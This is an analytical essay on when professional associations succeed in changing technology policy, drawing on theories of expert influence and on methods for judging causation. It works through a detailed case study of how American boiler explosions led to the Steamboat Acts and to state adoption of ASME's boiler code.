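# When professional associations change technology policy, and when they fail

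## Professional associations, their routes into policy, and what counts as success

Professional associations, such as the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), are membership bodies, each for people who practise one occupation. They run journals and conferences, set standards of conduct and look after their members' standing and income. Some have also tried to change government policy on a technology. Engineers have campaigned over exploding boilers, physicists over atomic weapons, biologists over recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), and physicians over tobacco, nuclear war and climate change. A few of these campaigns led to laws that officials enforced, but many produced little beyond publicity. Researchers who warn of catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) are now attempting something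 similar, so it is useful to know why the earlier results differed so much.

### What makes an occupation a profession

In *The system of professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that abstract knowledge sets professions apart from other skilled work. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes a passage saying that any occupation can obtain a licence, as beauticians have. An occupation with a body of theory can also redefine its problems, defend them against outsiders and take over new ones. A later review of Abbott's book describes the result as a survival-of-the-fittest contest over who gets to solve which problems.

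The other definition, which Saks defends in *Defining a Profession*, treats a profession as an occupation around which the state has drawn a legal boundary, usually with a register of those inside it. Knowledge may help an occupation win that boundary, but it does not decide the outcome. British physicians got theirs in 1858, when hospitals were still very dangerous. More recently, the British government earmarked herbalists for statutory regulation but not acupuncturists, who in Saks's judgement had equivalent expertise and arguably more unified organizations.

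Abbott argues that professions compete over jurisdiction, meaning the work and questions on which others recognize a profession as the authority. A licence determines who may prescribe a drug, but it has much less effect on whose opinion a legislator will seek about a new danger. Physicians have clear jurisdiction over burns and radiation sickness but none over missile strategy, so a medical campaign against nuclear weapons has to persuade people that the question is partly medical. AI researchers have plenty of abstract knowledge but, in most places, no licence.

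### Six kinds of organization

A headline that begins "Doctors call for" may refer to the American Medical Association or to an informal group of forty physicians. The difference matters because it determines who can make commitments on whose behalf.

| Kind | Who belongs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Professional association | People who practise one occupation | American Medical Association |
| Trade association | Firms in one industry | Mortgage Bankers Association |
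| Union | Employees who bargain together over pay and conditions | Professionals Australia, for engineers, scientists and managers |
| National academy | Scholars whom the existing members elect | US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government |
| Campaign group of professionals | Members of a profession who pursue one cause and do not speak for the whole profession | International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) |
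| List of signatories | People who put their names to one text | The Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955 against nuclear weapons, with eleven names |

These categories overlap. Professionals Australia also runs a registration service for engineers, much as an association would, and many associations defend their members' incomes as keenly as any union. Campaign groups of professionals are the hardest to place. *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process* (Andrews and Edwards, 2004) reports a survey of interest groups based in Washington, in which 38% were in the for-profit sector and 33% in the nonprofit sector. Another 24% were citizen groups, which form around a cause and have no occupational barrier to membership. A group like IPPNW forms around a cause but also restricts membership by occupation. *Disrupting Science* (Moore, 2007) found that American scientists built similarly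 mixed groups between 1945 and 1975, bridging "purely professional" and "purely political" organizations.

Scholars have divided their research along this line. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) excludes the AMA on the ground that its members do not lack political power. Findings about protest movements can therefore be applied to the AMA only with caution, though they probably fit campaign groups somewhat better.

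### Five routes into policy

Advising officials privately is the least visible route into policy. After the Second World War, Moore writes, American scientists advised the government on everything from which weapons to build to what students should learn. Epistemic communities (networks of experts who share causal beliefs and a policy aim) are also supposed to influence policy through advice. Advisers are in a weak position because officials can stop consulting them.

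Lobbying, which means pressing officials and legislators for a particular decision, is nearly universal among organized interests. In a 1980 survey that Andrews and Edwards cite, about 80% of Washington groups lobbied agencies and 78% lobbied legislative bodies. When groups lobby seems to matter more than how much. They work with allies to shape a bill's text while it is in committee, then turn to undecided legislators as the vote approaches. Nonprofit groups have weaker connections than business; 61% of them had asked one official to contact another on their behalf, compared with 89% of corporations and unions.

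When a profession writes standards, it writes the rule itself. A private body drafts a safety code, such as ASME's code for boilers, and the code becomes binding when a government adopts it, so legislators don't have to write the technical requirements themselves.

Withholding cooperation is the route closest to a strike. In the early 1950s the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, a pacifist group, urged scientists to renounce all research that might contribute to war, and some members refused military money. Refusal puts pressure on the government only if it cannot find other scientists, and the weapons programmes did not run short of them. Moore describes the refusers as a small group, while federal spending on scientific research and education rose from $50 million in 1939 to nearly $15 billion in 1970.

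Public campaigning covers everything aimed at citizens and the press, from lectures to marches. In *How to Save the World*, a study of movements against nuclear weapons, the sociologist David Meyer argues that experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public because other routes are blocked. He doubts that they do so out of faith in democracy. If he is right, public campaigns start with harder cases. Their low success rate would then be weak evidence of how well campaigning works, and comparing it with the success rate of private advice would be biased in favor of private advice.

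In practice, organizations combine these routes. Research summarized by Andrews and Edwards found that local civil rights movements had more influence over poverty programmes when they could both negotiate with agencies and protest. Explanations of why a route worked in one case and failed in another tend to involve seven conditions: demand for guidance, access, unity, lack of self-interest, a specific remedy, weak opposition and control of implementation.

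### What counts as success

Campaigners and their historians often run together four outcomes: attention, a rule on paper, enforcement, and less harm.

Attention is the easiest kind of success to achieve. Amenta and colleagues conclude that protest has its greatest influence at the start of the policy process, when legislators decide what to discuss. But the attention may be superficial. A study of 893 American television stories about interest groups found that citizen groups got on the news mostly by demonstrating, and that reporters covered the demonstrations more than the issues.

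To get a written rule adopted, someone has to settle its content and then find the votes. A campaign may influence the content without changing any votes. In a 1995 review of research on the US Congress, the political scientist Richard Smith described the success of interest groups as "low to moderate".

Then officials have to enforce the rule. They still need supporters at this stage, but most supporters leave around the time a law passes. Andrews and Edwards warn that unfavourable implementation can make a policy merely symbolic. In one case they describe, administrators at the US National Air Pollution Control Administration paid for local workshops on air quality to build a constituency that would back stricter enforcement.

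The purpose of a rule is to reduce harm, which has to be measured separately, for example by counting boiler explosions, lung cancers or warheads. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the rule.

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere shows why neither a treaty nor a Nobel prize is good evidence of changed conduct. The treaty followed a large international movement against testing, and the chemist Linus Pauling, one of its leaders, received the Nobel peace prize for 1962. Meyer points out that the number of tests then rose, because the nuclear powers that had signed kept testing underground. The treaty was a real success for campaigners who wanted less radioactive fallout, but not for those who wanted a slower arms race.

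Blocking a proposed rule is a fifth outcome, and several professions have been better at it than at anything else. Success is hard to measure because it leaves no statute or other visible change. Associations also get credit too easily, since most bills fail whether or not anyone opposes them. An association that opposes ten bills and sees nine fail may have stopped none of them.

Some groups seek none of these outcomes, or seek them only indirectly. The pacifist scientists wanted to appeal to their colleagues' consciences, so counting laws would not show whether they succeeded. Campaigning can also change a profession's own standing. According to Moore, scientists' public quarrels over military research helped weaken their political authority, even as scientific claims came to matter more in political debate.

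### Who caused the change

When a law passes two years after an association asks for it, the association made a difference only if the law, one of its clauses, or its date would have been different without the campaign. Amenta and colleagues set essentially this test, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign. For example, white Americans were already growing more supportive of racial equality before the civil rights movement, according to work by the sociologist Paul Burstein that Andrews and Edwards describe. The movement made the issue urgent. A historian would give the movement too much credit for civil rights law by ignoring the trend in opinion, and too little by looking only at that trend.

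Historians deal with this by following a decision through its documents, a method political scientists call process tracing. According to Amenta and colleagues, the documents must show that the campaign changed the plans of political leaders, the content of a proposal, the votes of representatives who were key to its passage, or the speed or manner of implementation.

Scholars disagree about how useful memoirs are as evidence of a movement's influence. Amenta and colleagues count them among the usual sources. Meyer thinks they offer little because officials like to claim policy changes as their own achievements, especially in national security. He prefers to look for changes that are hard to explain without the movement. He is surely right that a minister's leaving protesters out of a memoir is weak evidence that they had no influence. But a memoir is good evidence when an official credits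 them against his own interest, and a memo written before the outcome was known is even better.

BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, explains the main tests for judging what a piece of evidence can establish. A claim that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out, while one that passes remains possible. A "smoking gun" strongly supports a claim, though its absence does not refute it. Passing a "doubly definitive" test strongly supports a claim and failing it rules the claim out, but such tests are rarely available. Evidence too weak to do either is called a "straw in the wind".

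Bayes' rule shows why. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the association mattered by the chance of finding that evidence if the association mattered, divided by the chance of finding it if the association did not. The table applies this rule to a clause in an imaginary law, using invented figures and a starting probability of 50% that the association mattered.

| Evidence | Test | Chance of finding it if the association mattered | Chance if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if missing |
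|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister met the association's president that spring | Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| The association's proposal is older than the clause | Hoop | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| A drafter's memo names the association's text as the source | Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| A complete drafting file traces the clause to the association | Doubly definitive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

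Most claims of influence in organizations' own histories rest on evidence like that in the first two rows, namely that the organization met policymakers and asked for a change, and that the change then happened.

Whether a campaign counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s faded while military spending was rising and NATO was placing new missiles in Europe, so an observer in 1985 could fairly have called it a failure. Within a few years the Cold War was ending, and the big powers' stockpiles fell substantially over the following decades. Meyer thinks the movement contributed through the arms talks that the Reagan administration resumed under pressure. That is possible, but a longer chain of events leaves more room for other causes.

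### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Case histories come closest to showing how a campaign worked, because they can follow one decision from draft to enforcement. Their weakness is that scholars choose large and famous campaigns to write about. Smith also noticed that narrative accounts from outside academia make interest groups look far more influential than other research does. A theory can explain why a condition should matter, but testing whether it did requires cases that could have gone the other way.

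Statistical studies compare many issues or places at once and can account for public opinion or the party in power. Researchers who run them usually expect advocacy to affect policy, but *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* (Burstein 2020) reports that they are disappointed more often than not. *The Impact of Advocacy on Congressional Action* describes two opposing camps. One stresses that organized groups hold resources politicians can use and care more than the public does, while the other replies that politicians need votes and so follow public opinion. Studies of roll-call votes may miss earlier influence on what a bill contains, and groups may back proposals that were likely to win anyway. Averages can also hide variation. Of 50 positive effects of movements that Amenta and colleagues collected, 47 varied in size with another factor, most often the partisan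 context, which is a reason to ask when advocacy works before asking whether it works in general.

Experiments solve the counterfactual problem for a narrow question. A researcher who randomly assigns people to read a warning from a physician or from a politician can measure how much the messenger affects belief in the warning, but not whether a legislature would act on it. Surveys record whom people say they trust, and they are of limited use without a comparison group. Saks mentions a Swedish survey of public trust in a range of professions and near-professions, from lawyers to graphic designers. It included no ordinary occupations, so it could not show whether professional standing earned any extra trust.

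The record on AI is short. We can tell which of the associations' requests had reached a bill, a court or a company's policy by December 2026, but there has been much less time to observe enforcement or harm.

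## What theories of expert influence predict

*Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, is the standard account of how experts change policy. Haas wanted to explain why governments sometimes adopt a common policy on a technical problem, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. He argued that officials often don't know where their country's interests lie on complex problems, and that experts can shape how officials see those interests. Other theories assumed that each government knows its interests and pursues them.

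### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem and what would relieve it
- tests of validity, meaning agreed ways of deciding which claims in their field to accept
- a policy aim, which they pursue because they think it will improve human welfare

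Most groups lack at least one of these. Members of an interest group may share values and an aim without agreeing on causes. Members of a profession share methods and much of their knowledge but can want different policies. In Haas's example, economists are a profession, while Keynesian economists could be an epistemic community. The AMA is too broad to meet this definition. A campaign group such as IPPNW comes closer. The researcher Haydn Belfield has applied the idea to people who work on AI.

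Haas adds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Few groups may pass this test because, as Haas himself observes, the ties among members discourage them from recanting shared beliefs.

The process starts when officials are uncertain, either because they can only partly estimate a problem's consequences or because the result depends on what other governments do. They may not notice how little they understand until a crisis or a scientific discovery shocks them. A shock also upsets ordinary politics, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies will be or which policy will help them stay in power. That gives them a reason to ask for advice.

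Ministers can do little with raw data, so they next need someone to interpret it and explain what causes what, who stands to lose, and which measures could work. Experts who rule out some options as unworkable shape the decision, even though officials still make it. Officials may consult experts for cynical reasons, such as to gain support for a policy they have already chosen or to share the blame if it fails. Haas thinks that experts consulted for these reasons still sometimes get their own way.

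Finally, experts take up posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. Adler and Haas (1992) argue in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* that experts' influence lasts mainly through institutions they helped create.

In these theories, experts can influence policy without being right, or even having proof. In *Epistemic Communities* (2000), a reply to one of Haas's critics, Dunlop recalls Haas's study of the ozone layer. Atmospheric scientists united behind the hypothesis that chlorine from CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, was destroying ozone before anyone had confirmed it. They warned that the damage might be irreversible by the time proof arrived, and their firm agreement gave the warning its authority. Emanuel Adler's example is the experts whose ideas lay behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty,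 who had a theory of nuclear war that nobody could test.

Haas does not claim that experts usually win. He reports that earlier studies of American science policy found slight and passing influence at best, and that officials tended to settle the matter on political grounds when experts split into factions. The evidence for his theory is also thinner than its fame suggests. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) counted some 638 works that cite Haas's article but found that scholars rarely use its four-part definition to identify a community. Most use "epistemic community" loosely for any experts who give advice. Dunlop also warns that Haas's best-known case, on pollution in the Mediterranean, shows the most influence experts can have, not the usual amount.

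### When experts persuade

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) condensed the later research into a table of circumstances that make experts more persuasive. The left column below paraphrases Cross's entries. The right column, which is not in Cross's table, gives the nearest of the seven conditions.

| Experts are more likely to persuade when | Nearest condition |
|---|---|
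| The issue is uncertain because it is new or complex | Demand for guidance |
| The issue is uncertain and also politically salient | Demand for guidance |
| Officials are unhappy with past policies | Demand for guidance |
| The experts can reach all the top officials they need | Access |
| The experts anticipate what other players want and will do | None |
| They try to shape the opening terms of debate, not the decision itself | Specific remedy, but pointing the other way |
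| They work on technical matters, not broad political beliefs | Specific remedy |
| Competing networks are less cohesive or less sure of their aims | Unity, weak opposition |
| They share strong professional norms and high status | Unity |
| Respected quantitative data exist | None |
| The issue concerns natural systems, not social ones | None |
| Their aims fit the norms of existing institutions | Weak opposition |

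The entries are explanations scholars have offered, and nobody has measured how much each one adds to the chance of success. Cross drew on a summary by the political scientist Anthony Zito, and much of the underlying work is single case studies. Zito chose to study the European Union's acid rain policy because it looked like an easy test for expert influence.

Adding good data and a natural subject as an eighth condition would do little to explain why campaigns about boilers, tobacco smoke and a warming atmosphere fared differently, because all three have physical effects that people can measure.

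Cross hypothesizes that internal cohesion matters most. A cohesive group can get past its disagreements and present a single position, which outsiders take as a sign of a well-reasoned consensus. Cross proposes measuring cohesion by how rigorously a group selects and trains its members, how often and how informally they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. Measuring it this way avoids the circular argument that a group must have been cohesive because it won.

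The examples only partly support the hypothesis. In the late 1890s scientists stopped disputing whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera, and governments could then adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time. This is good evidence that agreement on the facts matters, but it shows little about social cohesion. Cross also interviewed the generals and admirals who represent their countries on the EU's military committee. They said they reached consensus easily, and they helped to write a long-term defence plan in 2005 that member states accepted. But these officers already sat inside the institution they advised, so it is hard to separate the effect of their cohesion from the effect of their access.

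### Access, self-interest and bargaining

Two critics, David Toke and Ronald Krebs, object that Haas takes experts' access to officials for granted. Officials hear from many people and may find others more convincing than the experts. According to Dunlop, Toke argues that Haas credits experts with influence that belongs partly to interest groups and social movements, and treats environmentalists as merely amplifying what scientists say. Krebs allows that experts may dominate decisions on technical questions, such as the consequences of pollution, but he thinks persuasion is "a rare and contingent outcome" on the basic issues of international politics. If Krebs is right, physicians might well change how a government monitors fallout without affecting whether it keeps nuclear weapons.

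Cross replies that many experts already work inside government and that governments often bring groups of experts together themselves, so these experts already have access. This is a fair answer, but when officials choose their advisers, a match between advice and policy is weak evidence of influence. Dunlop distinguishes communities that grew up independently from those whose members officials picked, sometimes to justify a decision they had already made. For instance, European leaders who wanted a monetary union appointed the Delors Committee to work out how to create one. Dunlop's own research on growth hormones in farming found experts in Europe and the United States who read the same evidence differently, and governments used those readings to justify different policies.

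Krebs also suspects that experts pursue their own professional interests or reflect their country's interests. Cross replies, largely by definition, that a group whose aims come from something other than its expertise is not an epistemic community, and that it will lose authority once its audience notices. That may be true, but it leaves open how often real associations meet the standard.

Evidence is mixed on whether economic interests determine the positions experts take. Haas cites atmospheric scientists employed by a company who held to their findings on ozone against the firm's immediate economic needs. *Professionalism and Monopoly of Expertise*, a study of American lawyers and administrative law from 1933 to 1937, argues that lawyers judge legal reforms by the likely effect on their own professional lives, and that one can explain their response to the new administrative law without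 referring to their ideology. The lawyers are probably the better guide to how an association behaves, because their whole profession's work was at stake rather than one employer's profits, and associations exist partly to protect that kind of interest.

The most damaging objection to Haas concerns bargaining. *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (Sebenius, 1992) describes an epistemic community as a natural coalition of believers that tries to grow into a winning coalition. The community's knowledge changes what the other parties think they would gain from a deal, but someone still has to negotiate it.

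Suppose a government expects a ban on some chemical to cost its industry $10 billion and prevent $4 billion of damage. It will reject the ban. If scientists convince it that the ban would prevent $15 billion of damage, the ban leaves the country $5 billion better off, and agreement becomes possible. Governments must still negotiate how long the phase-out lasts and who pays for substitutes. The scientists' expertise gives them no special advantage in settling those questions, and a party with less to lose from walking away may get most of what it wants.

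Dunlop defends Haas against the charge that he treats scientists as the bearers of truth, but agrees that Haas's framework cannot account for rival groups and bargaining. On this view, experts need allies. Scientists who studied whales lost influence over whaling policy in the 1970s, and Dunlop suggests that they may have turned this loss to their advantage by joining environmentalists, whose ideas were gaining support.

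Cross's closest reply is the example of the ambassadors whom member states send to the EU. They have instructions from home and good reasons to bargain hard, yet in Cross's account they mostly try to persuade one another, because they share a strong professional culture. This seems unlikely to help an association that faces a hostile industry in a legislature, because the two sides have no common culture to keep them from bargaining hard.

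### Power that does not depend on persuasion

Sociologists of the professions start from the authority an occupation already holds. In *Beyond Monopoly* (1987), Terence Halliday asked when a profession's technical authority extends to moral and political questions. Lawyers are well placed to extend theirs because their expertise is about rules. When a bar association calls a court procedure unfair, it is making both a technical and a moral judgement. Physicians who tell governments to give up nuclear weapons are going beyond their technical expertise, so they also need their audience to accept them as a moral authority.

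Evans (2021) observes in *How Professionals Construct Moral Authority* that contests over jurisdiction have a technical side and a moral side, and that scholars have mostly examined the technical side.

Abbott's theory of jurisdiction points to a second kind of power, which a profession has when the government depends on work within its jurisdiction. A health ministry that wants every patient asked about smoking needs doctors to ask, whether or not they have persuaded the ministry of anything. The doctors' standards affect how the policy is carried out, and the policy could fail if they refuse.

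### The seven conditions

The seven conditions are a synthesis of these theories, and no single author proposes all of them. The last condition is an inference from Abbott's account, and he does not state it in these terms.

| Condition | Where it comes from | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for guidance | Haas on uncertainty and crisis | Professions change policy as often when officials are confident and content |
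| Access | Haas, and Toke's and Krebs's objection to him | Professions with regular access to decision-makers do no better than outsiders |
| Unity | Haas on split experts; Cross on cohesion | Divided professions do as well as united ones against similar opponents |
| Disinterest | Krebs's objection and Cross's reply; Halliday on moral authority | Professions succeed as often when they visibly gain from the request |
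| Specific remedy | Haas on experts who propose particular policies | General warnings lead to binding rules as often as ready-made measures do |
| Weak opposition | Cross's table; Sebenius on bargaining | Professions do as well against a strong industry or ministry as against no one |
| Control of implementation | Abbott on jurisdiction | Officials impose policies just as easily on professions that must carry them out |

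Each condition is a claim about the odds of success, so a single contrary case is only weak evidence against it. In a later passage that Cross quotes, Haas made the stronger claim that politicians select new ideas "only after crises", which one clear exception would refute.

The conditions also affect one another. A profession may gain access because it is united, and a specific proposal may attract opposition that a vague one would have escaped. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and the famous campaigns cover only a handful of these. Case histories can therefore show that a condition influenced a particular decision, but not how much it matters independently of the others.

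### Where the theories disagree

Scholars disagree most clearly about salience, meaning how much the public and politicians care about an issue. Claudio Radaelli, in Cross's table, expects experts to have influence when an issue is both uncertain and salient. Haas draws nearly the opposite lesson from John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only in areas away from the "political whirl". Both could be right at different stages. Public alarm may push officials to ask for advice, and experts may then have the most influence after public attention fades and someone has to write the details. That would fit the finding by Amenta and colleagues that protest matters most at the start of the policy process. To test this, researchers could follow one issue over time and see whether experts' proposals survive better when attention rises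 or falls.

Cross and Haas also differ over uncertainty. Cross thinks uncertainty is normal in international affairs, and that more of it does not reliably give experts more influence. A crisis may lead officials to consult experts but not to follow their advice, and officials may turn to experts who had already earned their attention. If so, demand for guidance would better explain when campaigns get attention than which ones succeed.

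Theories also disagree about when experts have influence. Kal Raustiala, also in Cross's table, expects experts to affect the terms of the first debate more than the decision itself. If he is right, a profession that proposes a finished measure after others have defined the problem may be too late. But if it only defines the problem, it leaves someone else to write the rule.

Theories based on persuasion and theories based on control make different predictions about self-interest. If influence depends on trust, a profession that visibly profits from its own proposal should lose. But if influence depends on jurisdiction, the profession may still win, because the government cannot run the policy without it. Attempts to block a measure are a good test, because a profession can often succeed by declining to cooperate, without convincing anyone that it is acting unselfishly.

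## Engineers: boiler codes, sprinklers and the licensing of software work

Engineers had their clearest success with steam boilers. If a boiler's metal is too weak for the pressure inside, it bursts and throws iron and scalding water at anyone nearby. American engineers wrote rules for building boilers, and state governments turned those rules into law about a century after the first deadly steamboat explosion, in 1816.

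### The Steamboat Acts of 1838 and 1852

In 1817 Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel to make steamboats safer. The panel took scientific advice and recommended testing boilers and fitting two safety valves, one locked so the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored these recommendations, according to *The Future Of An Explosion*, in the magazine Invention & Technology.

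The Franklin Institute took up the problem of boiler explosions in 1830. Philadelphia's manufacturers, craftsmen and scientists had founded it six years earlier to promote the "mechanic arts". It was not quite a professional association, since it admitted people from several occupations, but American engineers did not yet have a national one. Its committee thought that nobody could persuade Congress to regulate boilers until someone found out what caused the explosions, and that a body whose motives the public would not suspect needed to do the research.

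The Institute could not afford experiments. That year an explosion aboard the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed perhaps 60 people, and Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham hired two investigators, but steamboat owners refused to help them. He then read about the Institute's inquiry in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments, which the Institute priced at about $1,500. This was the first federal money for private research. The Institute gained access because Ingham needed an answer and happened to read about its inquiry.

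The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache led the work. His team built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, and blew up test boilers in a quarry. A boiler exploded even when the team raised the pressure slowly, although Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst one. The tests also contradicted the theory that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and blew it apart. Adding water lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. This mattered because an engineer who believed the theory had a reason not to refill a boiler that was running dry.

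The Institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Congress was not interested at first. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, at President Van Buren's urging, but the House did not act until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) puts the deaths at 81, while *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) puts them at 151. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* in July. In August 1852 it replaced its inspection system for passenger steamers with a much stricter one.

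| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspectors | The district judge, when an owner applied | Federal officials, under nine supervising inspectors whom the president appointed |
| Who paid them | The owner, $5 per inspection | The government |
| What a boiler had to pass | An inspector's opinion that it was "sound and fit for use" | A yearly water-pressure test, at one and a half times working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
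| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new high-pressure boiler |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire "experienced and skilful" ones | Inspectors licensed them for a year at a time and could revoke the licence |
| Lawsuits after an explosion | The explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner disproved it | Congress dropped this rule at the owners' urging |

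Under the first Act, a strict inspector risked losing his only income, because owners could apply to another inspector. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could not tell by looking whether a plate would hold. Filling the boiler with cold water under pressure tested this fairly safely, because water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding. The first Act also relied on lawsuits to deter negligence, but passengers brought few, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

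In 1840, a report by the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce made the usual objection to regulation, that owners would protect the public anyway because accidents cost them money. Opposition had weakened by 1852. Eastern steamboat owners still tended to oppose regulation, but western owners wanted a new law, partly so that the government would pay for inspections. Steamboat owners also pushed for engineers to be licensed. Disasters added to the pressure. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the Act. That seems too high, since the estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most explosions happened.

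Some of the men who ran the engines did not welcome expert advice. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how they resisted a patented safety guard that the Treasury introduced after the Act. The scientists who studied boilers and the men who tended them were not yet one profession, and the men who tended them controlled whether a device worked in practice.

### Who deserves the credit

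The historian John Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" credits the Acts to public outcry and the united efforts of people with scientific and technical knowledge. White argues that regulation resulted solely from fear of sudden, random death. Disasters explain the timing well, at least in the House. But fear alone cannot explain what the Acts contained, and the Institute had recommended inspections and penalties before Congress adopted them. The Institute's claim to influence therefore passes a hoop test, which is necessary but not sufficient to prove it.

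It is also unclear how much the Acts reduced deaths. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper at Harvard, credits them with a dramatic fall. Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers, and found that boats were becoming safer long before the 1852 Act. Explosions per million person-miles fell by about 90% between 1825 and 1852. The 1838 Act made no detectable difference to this trend, but from 1853 to 1860 the rate averaged about 0.0024 per million person-miles, roughly 63% below the 0.0064 expected from the earlier trend.

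Some of that reduction may have had other causes. In the years just before 1852, many boats acquired "doctor pumps", which kept water flowing into the boilers while the boat was stopped. Eight years of data are too few to separate the effect of the pumps from that of the law with any confidence.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have saved more lives than regulation did. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and boatmen remained confused about explosions. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report that quoted the Institute's report at length. But when the researchers tested for a sudden drop from 1850 instead of 1852, they found no statistically significant one. Knowledge could plausibly have spread gradually and contributed to the long decline, but this is hard to test.

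### How a private code became law

The Steamboat Acts did not cover factories. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that an insurer counted 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, the year engineers founded ASME. The explosions killed 259 people and injured 555. ASME issued a code for testing boilers in 1884, but explosions continued. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts more than 2,000 in the association's first decade.

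On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, killing 58 people and injuring 117. (ASME gives the date as March 10, but *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published the next month in the insurer's magazine, The Locomotive, is probably right.) J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) reports that a manager at the insurer found no carelessness and blamed a defect that nobody could have discovered. If he was right, better inspection would not have been enough, and the state also needed rules on how to build boilers.

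Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and its five-man Board of Boiler Rules published detailed rules in 1908. The engineering firm J.F. Ahern writes that ASME helped overcome manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference", but this brief claim in a company's history of the code is weak evidence that the law depended on ASME. Ohio also enacted a boiler law after a May 1910 explosion in Canton that, according to Farm Collector, killed at least fifteen people.

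Separate state laws meant that manufacturers might have to build the same boiler differently for each state. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a uniform code. Meier was also president of a boiler company and an active member of the manufacturers' trade association, according to Invention & Technology. The chairman of the code committee, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. ASME involved manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies in the work, and published the first code in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages.

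States made the ASME code binding by requiring new boilers to comply with it. A comparison of state rules from 1921, reproduced by the California Department of Industrial Relations, lists seven states and the city of Detroit that required the code for new boilers. All of them used a safety factor of 5, so a boiler calculated to burst at 500 pounds per square inch could run at no more than 100.

Boilers already in use were a harder problem, because scrapping them all would have been expensive. California let fairly new ones run with a safety factor of 4.5 but required 5.5 for boilers over twenty years old with lap seams. The plates in a lap seam overlap, so an inspector could not see cracks between them.

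States also had to enforce the code. In 1919 Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Myers called it "the enforcement body" of ASME's code committee and wanted "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". The Board set common qualifications for inspectors and let manufacturers register boilers and file data on their construction. ASME gave the Board a seat on the code committee, so inspectors could tell the committee which rules were not working. The states kept the legal power to stop an owner from using a boiler.

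According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of its boiler code by the early 2000s. The laws cite ASME's text, which is unusually good evidence that ASME determined their content. But governments might have regulated boilers without the code, since Massachusetts and Ohio did so before it existed.

ASME offered a specific remedy, had access through former and serving officials, and faced weak opposition once manufacturers were helping to write the rules. It also had an interest in the outcome, since its president sold boilers. That probably helped the code get adopted, because manufacturers had reason to trust a code that one of them had proposed.

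### How much safer the code made boilers

Boiler and pressure-vessel accidents killed 127 people in North America in about the last decade of the 20th century, or fewer than 13 a year, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*. The insurer counted 259 deaths in the United States alone in 1880. Annual deaths therefore fell by about 95% while the American population grew more than fivefold. The two counts come from different organizations and may not cover the same accidents, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

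ASME credits its code, calling the safety record of vessels built to it "outstanding". One of at least two other explanations is that electric motors and internal combustion engines replaced many factory steam engines.

The other is insurance, which brought regular inspections. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, Fitch wrote that inspection took about half of all premium income, since insurers would rather prevent an explosion than pay for one. The paper lists 178,992 defects that inspectors found in 1915, including about 22,000 dangerous ones. Insurers had been inspecting boilers since 1866, half a century before the first states adopted the code.

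Fitch also gives some evidence that government rules worked without insurance. Most railway locomotives had no boiler insurance, and their explosions decreased noticeably after the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, took control of their design and inspection. However, those rules were not ASME's, and Fitch had only a year or two of figures.

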